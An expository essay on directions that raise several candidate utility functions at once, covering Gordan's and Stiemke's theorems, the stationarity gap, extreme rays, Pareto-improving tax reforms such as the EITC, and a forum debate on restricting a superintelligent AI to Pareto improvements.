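# Directions that improve every candidate utility function at once: when they exist, how common they are and where they run out

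## What does it mean to improve every candidate utility function at once?

A utility function assigns a number to every state of affairs, with higher numbers for better ones. Most of decision theory starts from one such function, but multi-objective optimisation and the economics of incomplete preferences start from several, u_1 to u_k. One cautious way to act on several functions is to make only changes that raise them all. Whether a small change can do this, and how rare such changes are, depends on the slopes of the functions and the angles between them.

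Each function in the set is a candidate because it might be the right measure of value. People can have more than one candidate for different reasons, and uncertainty is the most familiar. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, describes a decision-maker who is unsure of her future tastes or attitude to risk. Someone torn between two moral theories is in a similar position. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, describe a case where an observer is uncertain because they can identify only part of what other people prefer.

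Alternatively, the values themselves may leave some comparisons open. Joseph Raz's example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, is a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness in the word "better". Ruth Chang thinks the two careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Others suspect that one career is better but that we can't tell which.

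Two utility functions are enough to reproduce the pattern. Suppose the values of (u_1, u_2) are (5, 3) for the legal career and (3, 5) for the musical one. A pay rise for the lawyer adds 1 to both values, giving (6, 4). The improved legal career beats the original on both functions, but neither version beats the musical career on both. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, builds a general account on this idea, which he traces to Amartya Sen. He uses preference orderings instead of numbers. On his account, x is better than y if and only if x ranks above y in every permissible ordering. These orderings may contain gaps, which a utility function cannot, so the account is somewhat more general than one based on a set of utility functions.

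The geometry is the same whichever reading is correct, but the readings differ over what to do when no change raises every function. An uncertain person may learn more and drop some candidates, whereas someone whose values are really open may have nothing left to find out.

### The unanimity rule

*Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) gives the exact version for risky choices. It extends the classic expected utility theorem to a person who may be unable to rank two lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The other standard assumptions remain: preferences are transitive, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change their ranking, and rankings are preserved in the limit. Under these assumptions, there is a set U of utility functions such that lottery p is at least as good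 as lottery q exactly when every u in U has at least as high an expected value under p as under q. A 2002 draft of the paper quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern, who suggested in 1944 that without full comparability the theory would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not publish the details.

In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) say that a person "reserves judgment" when two functions in the set rank a pair of options in opposite orders. Their rule allows ties, so p counts as strictly better when no function gives it a lower value and at least one gives it a higher value. A common improving direction must meet a stricter standard, because every function has to rise. This difference matters less when the set of outcomes is finite, because Kurata and Nakamura show how to replace U with an equivalent set in which every strict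 preference appears as a strict increase in every function. They add to each function a small multiple of one extra function that rises with every strict preference.

The rule compares expected values, which can give a different verdict from comparing outcomes one by one. Suppose a coin toss decides between careers. Option X gives the improved legal career on heads and an equally improved musical career on tails. Option Y gives the ordinary musical career on heads and the ordinary legal career on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two results are incomparable. But X has an expected value of 5 on both utility functions and Y has an expected value of 4 on both, so the unanimity rule favours X. This is Caspar Hare's puzzle about risky actions, and Hare also thinks one ought to take X.

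### Gradients, half-spaces and cones

Now let the state of affairs be a point in d-dimensional space, for instance the amounts of money going to d programmes. The gradient g_i is the vector of slopes of u_i at the current point, one for each coordinate. A small step v changes u_i by about g_i·v, the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The error in this approximation shrinks faster than the step does. When v has length one, g_i·v is the directional derivative, the rate at which u_i rises along v. Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, write the same approximation for all the functions together, with the gradients as rows of a matrix called the Jacobian. They minimise losses rather than maximise utilities, so their steps have the opposite sign.

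The dot product also equals the length of g_i times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is positive exactly when that angle is less than 90 degrees. Unless g_i is zero, the directions that raise u_i therefore fill a half-space, the region on one side of the flat boundary through the origin at right angles to g_i. This is half of all directions.

A common improving direction lies in all k half-spaces, and the improvement cone is the set of all such directions. A cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. This one is also convex, because if v and w each raise every function, so does v + w.

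The convex hull of the gradients is the set of all their weighted averages, and the gradient cone is the set of all their sums with non-negative weights. The dual cone is the set of vectors at an angle of at most 90 degrees to every vector in the gradient cone. If no gradient is zero, the improvement cone is the dual cone without its boundary, where at least one function has slope zero. A common improving direction exists exactly when the convex hull does not contain the zero vector.

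### Two gradients in the plane

Take two candidates whose gradients at the current point are g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length one and their dot product is −0.6, so the angle between them is about 127 degrees. Quinton and Rey say that two vectors "conflict" when their dot product is negative, and these two do. Following either gradient lowers the other function. There are still directions that raise both:

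| Direction v | Rate for u_1 (g_1·v) | Rate for u_2 (g_2·v) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along g_1 | 1 | −0.6 | u_2 falls |
| (−0.6, 0.8), along g_2 | −0.6 | 1 | u_1 falls |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.2 | both rise |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | both rise |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | u_2 rises, u_1 level to first order |

Let v = (x, y). Moving along v raises the first candidate when x > 0 and the second when 0.8y > 0.6x, that is, when y > 0.75x. The improvement cone is therefore the wedge between the rays at about 36.9 and 90 degrees from the horizontal axis. It is about 53.1 degrees wide, so it contains about 14.8% of all directions. The opposite wedge is the same size and contains the directions that lower both functions. The remaining directions, about 70.5%, raise one function and lower the other.

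The general formula for two candidates follows from the same picture. Each gradient has an arc of 180 degrees of improving directions centred on it. If the gradients coincide, so do the arcs. Turning one gradient away by φ degrees takes φ degrees off the overlap, which leaves 180 − φ. As a share of the full circle, that is

share = (180 − φ) / 360 = 1/2 − φ/360.

If the two gradients point the same way, 50% of directions improve both utility functions. The share is 25% if the gradients are at right angles and 0% if they point in opposite directions. The formula also holds in more than two dimensions, because only the part of v in the plane of the two gradients affects the two dot products, and for a uniformly random v that part is equally likely to point in any direction within the plane.

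### Why no common unit is needed

Multiplying u_2 by 1,000 changes its gradient to (−600, 800) and multiplies every value of g_2·v by 1,000. No value changes sign, so the half-space and the improvement cone stay the same. Adding a constant to u_2 doesn't change its gradient. Quinton and Rey state the general result that multiplying the gradients by any positive factors doesn't change the dual cone.

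Methods that add the functions together depend on how each function is scaled. In the example, suppose we follow the gradient of u_1 + a·u_2, which is (1 − 0.6a, 0.8a). Then u_1 changes at a rate of 1 − 0.6a, and u_2, in its original units, changes at a rate of a − 0.6. Both rates are positive only if a lies between 0.6 and about 1.67. Outside that range the sum still rises, but one of the candidates falls. Someone who uses the sum therefore needs to know how many units of u_1 a unit of u_2 is worth.

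For moral theories, that exchange rate may not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes an agent who can save five people by killing one, and who divides her belief evenly between classical utilitarianism and a theory that forbids killing the innocent. To maximise expected moral value, she must weigh four net deaths on one theory against a violated prohibition on the other, and it is unclear what could make one larger than the other. The unanimity test does not require this comparison, but it gives no answer here because the two theories rank the options in opposite orders.

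Dubra and colleagues show that two sets of utility functions yield the same preferences over lotteries if and only if they generate the same closed convex cone once constant functions are included. Preferences therefore stay the same if we multiply a function by a positive factor or add to the set a weighted average of functions already in it. We have more freedom in choosing functions when we consider only directions at a single point. Any smooth transformation of u_i with a positive slope, such as the exponential, multiplies the gradient by a positive number and so leaves the cone of improving directions unchanged. With lotteries, such a transformation could change the ranking of expected values.

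Changing the units of the coordinates does change the share of directions that improve both functions. If the second coordinate in the example came in units ten times as large, the gradients would be (1, 0) and (−0.6, 8), about 94 degrees apart, and the share would rise from 14.8% to 23.8%. The same physical changes would still improve both functions, but "a random direction" would mean something different. Whether a common improving direction exists therefore doesn't depend on the units of the functions or the coordinates.

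### Directions, steps and options

A common improving direction improves every candidate utility function for infinitesimal moves from one point. This does not guarantee that a finite step improves them all, and discrete options may have no path between them. For lotteries, the difference between infinitesimal and finite moves nearly disappears. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so each function has the same gradient everywhere, and a direction that is good at the start stays good as long as the probabilities remain between 0 and 1. Linearity also lets Danan and colleagues state the unanimity rule as a lemma about directions, in which p is at least as good as q exactly when the difference p − q lies in a certain closed convex cone.

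Curved utility functions break this link. If u_1 is x − x², its gradient at the origin is (1, 0), as in the example, but a step of t times (1, 2) raises it only while t is less than 1. When the options are discrete, there may be a direction that improves every function but no available option along it. There may also be a distant option that is better on every function when no direction improves them all. This can happen even with one candidate function, at a local maximum that is lower than another one elsewhere.

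Pareto optimality compares a point with every available point, near or far. A point is Pareto-optimal if no available point is at least as good for every candidate and better for at least one. It is weakly Pareto-optimal, a weaker condition, if no available point is better for every candidate. The improved legal career at (6, 4) and the musical career at (3, 5) are both Pareto-optimal. A legal career at (6, 3) would be only weakly Pareto-optimal, because no available career is better on both functions, but (6, 4) is equal on the first and better on the second.

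An agent who swaps freely between incomparable options can end up worse off on every utility function. She might trade the improved legal career for the musical one, then the musical one for the ordinary legal career, finishing at (5, 3), which is lower on both functions than where she started. This can't happen if she moves only when every function rises, because no function ever falls. But she may then get stuck because no available move raises every function, and where she ends up depends on where she started.

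Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, recommends partially ordered objectives of this general kind for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people. He considers their largest difficulty to be deciding how to act when options are incomparable. His possible responses include doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching harder for a clearly preferable action. For small changes, searching harder can succeed only if the improvement cone is not empty.

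## When does a common improving direction exist?

If a third candidate with gradient g_3 = (−0.6, −0.8) is added to the two-gradient example, every pair of candidates still has common improving directions, but no direction improves all three. The common directions fill a wedge of about 53 degrees for each pair that includes the first candidate, and about 74 degrees for the second and third. A direction (x, y) improves the first candidate only if x > 0, the second only if y > 0.75x, and the third only if y < −0.75x. When x > 0, the last two conditions cannot both hold, because y would have to be both positive and negative.

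In the plane, a drawing of the half-spaces shows whether a common improving direction exists. With thirty candidates and a thousand coordinates, the half-spaces can't be drawn, and there are too many directions to try. Paul Gordan proved a theorem in 1873 that turns the search for a direction into a question about weighted sums of the gradients.

### Gordan's alternative

For any finite list of gradients g_1 to g_k, exactly one of these statements is true:

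- There is a direction v with g_i·v > 0 for every i.
- There are weights w_1 to w_k, none negative and not all zero, with w_1g_1 + … + w_kg_k = 0.

This is the modern wording, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Motzkin transposition theorem*. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to 1, so cancelling weights exist exactly when the convex hull of the gradients contains the zero vector.

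It takes one line of algebra to show that the two statements can't both be true. For any weights and any direction v,

w_1(g_1·v) + … + w_k(g_k·v) = (w_1g_1 + … + w_kg_k)·v.

The right-hand side is zero if the weighted gradients sum to zero, but the left-hand side is positive if v raises every candidate utility function, because none of its terms is negative and at least one is positive.

The harder half is to show that a common improving direction must exist whenever no weights cancel the gradients. The lecture notes *Convex Separation Theorems* do this by constructing one. The convex hull of finitely many gradients is closed and bounded, so it has a point p nearest to the origin, and p is not zero because the hull does not contain the origin. Now take any other point x in the hull. The straight line from p to x stays inside the hull, so no point on it is closer to the origin than p is.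 For every t between 0 and 1,

|p + t(x − p)|² ≥ |p|².

Expanding the left-hand side, subtracting |p|² and dividing by t gives 2p·(x − p) + t|x − p|² ≥ 0. As t shrinks to zero the last term vanishes, which leaves p·(x − p) ≥ 0, or

p·x ≥ |p|² > 0.

Each gradient is itself a point of the hull, so p·g_i is positive for every i, and p is a common improving direction.

For the original two gradients, (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), the hull is the line segment between them. Its nearest point to the origin is the midpoint, (0.2, 0.4), whose dot product with each gradient is 0.2. The midpoint lies in the direction (1, 2) from the earlier table, along which both candidates rose at the same rate.

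### Weights as a certificate

With g_3 included, the weights 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.3125 cancel the gradients:

0.375·(1, 0) + 0.3125·(−0.6, 0.8) + 0.3125·(−0.6, −0.8) = (0, 0).

The second coordinates cancel only if g_2 and g_3 have equal weights. The first coordinates then cancel only if the weight on g_1 is 1.2 times each of those weights.

Ramdas and Peña (2014), in *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins*, call such weights a certificate. Anyone can check them with a few multiplications, without searching through directions. A proposed improving direction v is just as easy to check, since k dot products are enough to confirm that it raises every candidate.

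We can also use the certificate to measure the conflict. For any direction v, the weighted sum of the three rates of change is zero. If v raises u_1 at a rate of 1, the rates for u_2 and u_3 must therefore add up to −1.2, so at least one of these two utilities falls at a rate of 0.6 or more.

The weights depend on the units of each utility function, so they don't measure how much each candidate matters. Multiplying u_2 by 1,000 makes its gradient 1,000 times longer, which reduces its weight relative to the others to a thousandth of what it was.

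If one candidate's gradient is zero, a weight of 1 on that candidate and 0 on the rest is a certificate. For example, when one candidate is at its peak, no small move can raise them all. We call a point Pareto-stationary if it has no common improving direction. When moves in every direction are available, every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, but a Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto-optimal.

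Gordan's theorem is about slopes at one point. *Gordan-type alternative theorems and vector optimization revisited* (Flores-Bazán, Flores-Bazán and Vera, 2011) traces its first extension to convex functions to a 1957 result by Fan, Glicksberg and Hoffman. For utilities, the result requires concave functions, whose slopes never increase along a line, and a convex set of available points. Then either some available point is better than the current one for every candidate, or some non-negative weights, not all zero, make the current point a maximum of the weighted sum of utilities. In the second case, no available point, nearby or distant, is better for every candidate.

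### The gradient cone and its dual

*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) defines both the gradient cone and the dual cone, and calls the directions in the dual cone "non-conflicting". In the two-gradient example, the gradient cone runs from 0 to about 127 degrees, and the dual cone is the 53-degree wedge found earlier, including its edges.

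Cancelling weights flatten the dual cone completely. Suppose w_1 is positive and g_1 is not zero. Rearranging the weighted sum gives

−g_1 = (w_2/w_1)g_2 + … + (w_k/w_1)g_k,

so the gradient cone contains −g_1 as well as g_1. A vector v in the dual cone must then satisfy both g_1·v ≥ 0 and −g_1·v ≥ 0, which forces g_1·v = 0. The whole dual cone lies in the flat boundary at right angles to g_1 and has no interior. If no weights cancel the gradients, the nearest point p has a positive dot product with each of them. Small changes to p keep those products positive, so the dual cone does have an interior.

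As long as no gradient is zero, a common improving direction therefore exists exactly when the gradient cone contains no line through the origin. With all three gradients of the example, the gradient cone is the entire plane and the dual cone contains only the zero vector. For two opposite gradients, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the gradient cone is the horizontal axis and the dual cone is the vertical axis. A vertical move is then non-conflicting in the sense of Hu and colleagues, but it doesn't raise either candidate utility to first order.

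### The best guaranteed rate

If v has length one, then whichever candidate is right, its rate of change along v is at least min_i g_i·v, the lowest of the k rates. The best guaranteed rate is the largest value of this minimum over all unit directions. If a common improving direction exists, this rate equals the length of p, the shortest weighted average of the gradients. We call this length the stationarity gap, γ, following Sampaio's *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (2026).

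To see why, note that the minimum of several numbers is never larger than their weighted average. For any unit v and any non-negative weights that add up to 1,

min_i g_i·v ≤ (w_1g_1 + … + w_kg_k)·v ≤ |w_1g_1 + … + w_kg_k|.

Choosing the weights that produce p shows that no direction guarantees more than γ. The direction p/|p| does guarantee γ, because p·g_i ≥ |p|² for every i. Therefore

max over unit v of min_i g_i·v = γ, whenever γ > 0.

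Ramdas and Peña prove the same identity from the minimax theorem of game theory. In the two-gradient example, γ is the length of (0.2, 0.4), about 0.447. Either candidate alone could rise at a rate of 1, so requiring both to rise cuts the available rate by more than half. For two gradients of length one at an angle φ, γ is cos(φ/2), which is about 0.71 at a right angle and falls to zero as the gradients become opposite.

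The identity can fail when γ is zero. With g_3 included, the best guaranteed rate is about −0.447, so every unit step lowers some candidate utility at least that fast. The identity would hold in every case if we also allowed vectors of length less than one, because the zero vector guarantees a rate of zero.

The gap also measures how accurately we need to know the gradients. An error of size e in a gradient changes the rate along a unit direction by at most e, so if every estimated gradient is off by less than γ, p still raises every candidate utility. Errors of exactly γ can leave no common improving direction, because subtracting p from every gradient shifts the hull so that it contains the origin. In the two-gradient example, each gradient could be off by any amount less than 0.447 and p would still raise both utilities.

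Numerical calculations rarely produce weights that cancel the gradients exactly. If a weighted average of the gradients has length 0.01, a common improving direction may still exist, but by the inequality above, no unit direction can improve every utility at a rate above 0.01. Ramdas and Peña state a version of Gordan's theorem in which, for any threshold, either some unit direction improves every utility at a rate above the threshold, or some weighted average of the gradients has length at most the threshold.

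The units of the functions affect the size of γ but not whether it is zero. Multiplying u_2 by 1,000 in the two-gradient example raises γ from 0.447 to about 0.80, so values of γ can be compared across problems only if the functions have comparable scales. Hu and colleagues note that γ varies continuously from point to point if the gradients do. In that case, if a point has a common improving direction, all points close enough to it also have one.

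### None worse, at least one better

A less demanding person might accept a move that raises some candidates and leaves the rest level. The matching theorem is due to Erich Stiemke. Exactly one of these statements is true:

- There is a direction v with g_i·v ≥ 0 for every i and g_i·v > 0 for at least one.
- There are weights w_1 to w_k, all strictly positive, with w_1g_1 + … + w_kg_k = 0.

If three candidates have gradients (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights 1/2, 1/2 and 0 cancel them, so no direction raises all three. The third weight has to be zero because nothing offsets the second coordinate of (0, 1). Stiemke's theorem therefore guarantees a direction that raises at least one candidate and lowers none. Moving along (0, 1) does this, since it raises the third candidate and leaves the other two level. In the earlier three-gradient example, all the weights are positive, so even this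 weaker improvement is impossible.

The same one-line calculation shows that the two statements cannot both hold. We can show that one of them must hold by using a lemma that Julius Farkas published in 1902. For any vector b, either b lies in the gradient cone, or some v satisfies g_i·v ≥ 0 for every i and b·v < 0, but not both. The proof again uses a nearest point, this time the point of the gradient cone nearest to b.

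Now suppose that no direction raises any candidate without lowering another. Then for each j, no v satisfies both g_j·v > 0 and g_i·v ≥ 0 for every i. By Farkas' lemma with b = −g_j, the vector −g_j lies in the gradient cone, so the gradients have a weighted sum equal to zero in which every weight is non-negative and the weight on g_j is positive. Adding these sums over all j gives a zero sum in which every weight is positive. Perng (2017) lists 28 theorems equivalent to Farkas' lemma, including Gordan's theorem, Stiemke's theorem and von Neumann's minimax theorem.

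"Level" here means that the slope is zero, so a step in a level direction can still change the utility. For example, u_1 = x − y² has gradient (1, 0) at the origin, so its slope along (0, 1) is zero, but a step of length t in that direction lowers it by t². If every utility has a strictly positive slope in some direction, a short enough step in that direction raises them all.

### Infinitely many candidates

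If someone is unsure about a continuous parameter, such as the degree of risk aversion, there are infinitely many candidates, and Gordan's alternative can fail. Suppose the gradients are all the vectors (a, b) with b > 0, together with (1, 0). A direction (x, y) that raises every candidate with b > 0 must have x = 0, because otherwise a large enough a of the right sign would make ax + by negative. But the candidate with gradient (1, 0) has zero slope in any direction with x = 0, so there is no common improving direction. The hull does not contain the origin either, because any weighted average that includes a vector with b > 0 has a positive second coordinate, and the only other average is (1, 0) itself.

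The proof fails when it picks the hull's nearest point to the origin, because there isn't one. The hull contains (0, b) for every positive b, so its points get arbitrarily close to the origin without reaching it. *Separating Hyperplane Theorems* (Border, 2016) shows that two disjoint convex sets can be separated with a positive gap when one is closed and the other is compact, which in finite dimensions means closed and bounded. The origin alone is a compact set, so the hull only needs to be closed. If the set of gradients is compact, its hull is compact too, and Gordan's alternative holds. The proof in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM* (2026) also relies on a compact hull to obtain a direction. The converse needs no such condition. If every candidate's rate of increase along v is at least some fixed positive number, the hull cannot contain the origin.

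We can scale every gradient to length one without changing the half-spaces. The family then becomes the upper half of the unit circle, including the endpoint (1, 0) but not (−1, 0). Some gradients therefore point almost directly opposite (1, 0), but none points exactly opposite. Adding the missing endpoint makes the set compact, and then (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel with equal weights.

An infinite family can also have a common improving direction but no positive lower bound on how fast the candidates improve. If the gradients are (0, 1), (0, 1/2), (0, 1/3) and so on, moving along (0, 1) raises every candidate, but the rates of increase approach zero. Neither problem arises if, for example, the candidates are indexed by risk aversion from 0 to 5 inclusive and the gradient varies continuously with it.

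### Adding constraints

Sometimes a budget or a law rules out some directions. Suppose that a direction v is allowed only if c_j·v ≥ 0 for each of several constraint vectors c_j. Theodore Motzkin extended Gordan's theorem to such cases in his thesis, published in 1936, according to the history *Different motivations and goals in the historical development of the theory*. Either some allowed direction raises every candidate, or the gradients and constraint vectors have a weighted sum of zero, where no weight is negative and at least one gradient has a positive weight.

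For example, suppose the two coordinates are spending on two programmes and total spending cannot rise, so the constraint vector is (−1, −1). In the two-gradient example, every common improving direction increases spending on both programmes, so none of them fits the budget. The certificate puts weights of 7/12 and 5/12 on the gradients, which gives an average gradient of (1/3, 1/3), and a weight of 1/3 on the constraint. Under this average, an extra unit of money is worth the same in either programme, so moving money between them gains nothing.

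### Tax reform

Economists use the same mathematics to ask whether a change in taxes could benefit everyone. Each utility function now belongs to a different household, and a direction v is a list of small tax changes. Ahmad and Stern (1984), in *The Theory of Reform and Indian Indirect Taxes*, assume that producer prices are fixed, so consumers bear the full tax on goods. A small rise in the tax on a good then costs a household the rise multiplied by the amount of the good it buys. If the vector x_h lists the purchases of household h, the household gains when x_h·v is negative. Let r be the gradient of tax revenue, which accounts for people buying less of a good when its tax rises.

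Ahmad and Stern look for a reform that raises revenue without making any household worse off. If one exists, the government can use part of the extra revenue to cut the tax on a good that everyone buys, and every household gains. By Farkas' lemma, such a reform exists unless r is a sum of the vectors x_h with non-negative weights. If a planner used these weights to value an extra rupee to each household, current taxes would satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum, and the planner would see no benefit in any small tax change.

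Suppose there are two goods, food and fuel, and two households that buy (3, 1) and (1, 3). If there are no taxes yet, the revenue gradient r is total purchases, (4, 4). This is the sum of the two purchase vectors with equal welfare weights, so no reform can benefit both households without losing revenue. Now suppose existing fuel taxes are so high that raising them brings in little, and r is (4, 0.5). The only weights that reproduce r are about 1.44 and −0.31. Because one is negative, there must be a reform that benefits both households without losing revenue. For example, raising the food tax by 1 and cutting the fuel tax by 4 saves the first household 1 and the second 11, and revenue still rises by 2.

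In earlier work with Indian data for 1974/75, Ahmad and Stern sorted households into as many groups as there were goods, and some of the welfare weights were negative. When only one set of weights fits, as in the food and fuel example, a negative weight proves that an improvement exists. When there are more households than goods, many sets may fit, and a negative weight in one of them does not prove that an improvement exists. The 1979/80 data have 28 household groups and nine groups of goods, so Ahmad and Stern use linear programming to maximise revenue without making any group worse off. They present Pareto-improving directions for those data, but a reform that benefits each group on average could still hurt some households within a group. They point out that dividing the population more finely makes an improvement harder to find.

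Ahmad and Stern describe their result as essentially a special case of a proposition by Guesnerie (1977), in *On the direction of tax reform*. Guesnerie also pointed out that sometimes every Pareto-improving tax change requires inefficient production. Ahmad and Stern reply that adding a tax instrument that returns spare revenue to consumers would usually solve this problem.

*Pareto-Improving Tax Reforms and the Earned Income Tax Credit* (Bierbrauer, Boyer and Hansen, 2023) applies the idea to income tax, with a continuum of taxpayers. Its test uses a function R(y), the revenue gained per dollar of extra tax on everyone who earns more than y, after people adjust how much they work. The government returns any revenue to everyone in equal payments. If each taxpayer has a welfare weight and the weights add up to 1, the weighted gain from this reform is R(y), from the payments, minus the total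 weight on people earning more than y, who pay the extra dollar. The weights rule out an improvement only if these two amounts are equal at every income.

So R(y) has to behave like the total weight above y. If no weight is negative, R stays between 0 and 1 and never increases with income. Bierbrauer and colleagues prove that these conditions hold exactly when no Pareto-improving direction exists. If R is negative somewhere, a tax cut there pays for itself. If R exceeds 1, a tax rise brings in enough to compensate even those who pay more. If R increases between two incomes, the government can cut marginal rates around the lower one and raise them around the higher one, which reduces taxes in between and still increases revenue. Any inefficient tax system can therefore be improved by changing rates in only one or two income brackets.

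The Earned Income Tax Credit, which the United States introduced in 1975 for low earners with children, was a two-bracket reform of this kind. It cut marginal tax rates by 10 percentage points on earnings up to $4,000 and raised them by the same amount between $4,000 and $8,000. Bierbrauer and colleagues estimate that the earlier system was inefficient for single parents. In their main case, Californian single parents with two children, R was negative between about $1,500 and $5,400 and rose between $5,000 and $6,000. The finding largely held when they changed the assumed labour responses, the state and the number of children.

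In the main estimate, a common improving direction existed in 1975, but Congress did not choose one. The 1975 credit raised nobody's tax bill, but by this estimate it lost revenue. In the model this reduces the payment to everyone, so people with no earnings end up worse off. The result depends on how strongly people respond to taxes when deciding whether to work at all. The main estimate uses an average elasticity of 0.58, and the reform becomes Pareto-improving above 0.84, a level that some earlier studies support. A wider credit, with lower marginal rates from $1,246 to $5,748 and higher ones from there to $10,250, would have been Pareto-improving even in the main estimate. The 1979 expansion, which cut marginal rates above $4,000 and extended the credit to $10,000, went in a Pareto-improving direction, both in the main estimate and under the alternative labour responses.

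## Which candidates decide the answer, and what if one opposes the rest?

Each new candidate utility function adds a half-space that every common improving direction must lie in. Adding a candidate therefore either shrinks the improvement cone or leaves it unchanged.

It stays the same if the new gradient is a non-negative mixture of the old ones. Suppose g = a_1g_1 + … + a_kg_k, where no a_i is negative and at least one is positive. Then

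g·v = a_1(g_1·v) + … + a_k(g_k·v),

which is positive whenever v raises all the existing candidates. In the two-gradient example, (0, 1) equals 0.75·g_1 + 1.25·g_2, so a candidate with that gradient rules out nothing new. Someone torn between two moral theories does not become any more cautious by adding a weighted average of them to the set. Ahmad and Stern's warning about dividing the population more finely has the same explanation. A group's average purchases are a mixture of its households' purchases, so a reform that benefits every household also benefits the average, but the reverse can fail.

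As long as the existing candidates have a common improving direction, a newcomer with a non-zero gradient g has one of three effects:

- If g lies in the gradient cone, the improvement cone stays the same.
- If −g lies in the gradient cone, no common improving direction is left.
- Otherwise, the improvement cone loses some of its directions but not all.

The second case follows from Gordan's alternative. The old gradients could not cancel alone, so any non-negative weights that cancel the enlarged set must put a positive weight on g. Dividing by that weight expresses −g as a sum of the old gradients with non-negative weights. Outside the first case, Farkas' lemma gives a direction v with g_i·v ≥ 0 for every old candidate and g·v < 0. Adding to v a small enough multiple of a direction that improves every old candidate gives a direction that raises all of them and still lowers the new one.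 The new candidate therefore rules out at least one direction that improved all the old ones.

The gradient cone in the two-gradient example is about 127 degrees wide. Adding a candidate whose gradient points in a random direction therefore has a 35% chance of leaving the improvement cone unchanged, a 35% chance of emptying it and a 30% chance of narrowing it. The third candidate from earlier, with gradient (−0.6, −0.8), empties it. A candidate with gradient (−0.8, 0.6) would narrow it from 53 to 37 degrees and make g_2 redundant, because g_2 would then lie between the other two gradients.

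A candidate that is redundant at one point may matter at another, because gradients change direction from point to point. A redundant candidate can also lower the best guaranteed rate of improvement. Adding the gradient (0, 0.1) to the example doesn't change the improvement cone, but it reduces the stationarity gap from 0.447 to just under 0.1, because that candidate's utility can only rise slowly.

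### Extreme rays

A ray of the gradient cone is extreme if no vector on it is a sum of vectors from the cone that point in other directions. When a common improving direction exists, the extreme rays generate the gradient cone, and each contains at least one of the candidates' gradients. We can then keep one candidate per extreme ray and discard the rest without changing the improvement cone.

In two dimensions there are at most two extreme rays, so two candidates determine the answer even if the set has thousands. In three or more dimensions, every candidate can be extreme. For example, if the gradients are spaced around a circular cone like the ribs of an umbrella, none is a mixture of the others.

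Random gradients usually have few extreme rays. In *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, Cover and Efron (1967) assume that reversing any of the vectors leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and that any d of them are linearly independent. Given that all k vectors lie in a common half-space, the expected number of extreme rays rises towards 2(d − 1) as k grows.

The proof works by counting. Fix the k lines along which the gradients lie, and let chance decide only which way each gradient points along its line. The k boundaries at right angles to these lines cut the space into a number of regions, C(k, d), which does not depend on the angles between them. Each region is the improvement cone for exactly one choice of signs, and symmetry makes all the choices equally likely. Each flat side of a region corresponds to one extreme ray of the matching gradient cone, so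 we only need the average number of sides. The other k − 1 boundaries cut each boundary into C(k − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece is a side of two regions. The average is therefore

2k · C(k − 1, d − 1) / C(k, d).

For large k, C(k, d) is close to 2k^(d−1)/(d − 1)!, and the ratio tends to 2(d − 1).

In ten dimensions, the formula gives about 16.3 extreme candidates out of 20, 17.8 out of 50 and just under 18 out of 100, approaching a limit of 18. In three dimensions the limit is 4, which Cover and Efron call "perhaps surprising" because there are always at least 3 extreme candidates.

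Both conditions matter. When there are many more candidates than dimensions, symmetric random gradients very rarely share a half-space, so the result describes an unusual event. Symmetry also makes each gradient as likely to point one way as the opposite way, but plausible theories of value probably agree on a good deal. If the gradients are (x, y, 1), with x and y drawn from a normal distribution, they always share a half-space, and the extreme rays correspond to the corners of the convex hull of the points (x, y). The expected number of corners grows without limit as candidates are added.

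### An exact opposite

If one candidate has gradient g and another has −g, no direction v raises both, because g·v would have to be both positive and negative. This holds in any number of dimensions, however well the other candidates agree. It also holds if the opposing gradient is as small as −0.001g.

Opposition between two candidates rules out a direction that improves both only if their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If the gradients are 179 degrees apart, 1/360 of all directions still raise both candidates, although for gradients of length one the best rate guaranteed for both is below 0.01. Even when the two are exactly opposed, a person who accepts moves that raise some candidates and lower none may have many to choose from, because the directions that leave both members of the pair unchanged to first order span d − 1 of the d dimensions.

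### Vetoes in a large population

When each candidate belongs to a different person, a large population makes it more likely that someone opposes someone else. In an online forum debate about AI alignment, participants discussed a proposal to limit a superintelligent AI to actions that are Pareto improvements for everyone, compared with a world without superintelligence. The proposal's opponent argued that no action would qualify.

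In the opponent's example, Bob believes that any AI powerful enough to decide the world's future has a duty to punish heretics. He would rather have no such AI than one that neglects this duty. Dave is a heretic and strongly objects to being punished. Punishing Dave would leave him worse off than if there were no such AI, and sparing him would be worse than having no such AI by Bob's values, so two such people among billions are enough to rule out every option.

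A critic replied that fanatics want other things too. Suppose the AI can produce 20 cakes, and one fanatic gains 1 from each cake he gets and loses 1 from each cake a heretic gets. If he gets 11 cakes and nine heretics get one each, he gains 2 and each heretic gains 1. His gradient and theirs are not exactly opposed, because the heretics don't mind how many cakes he has. The opponent answered that Bob can't be compensated this way, because his objection doesn't depend on what he receives.

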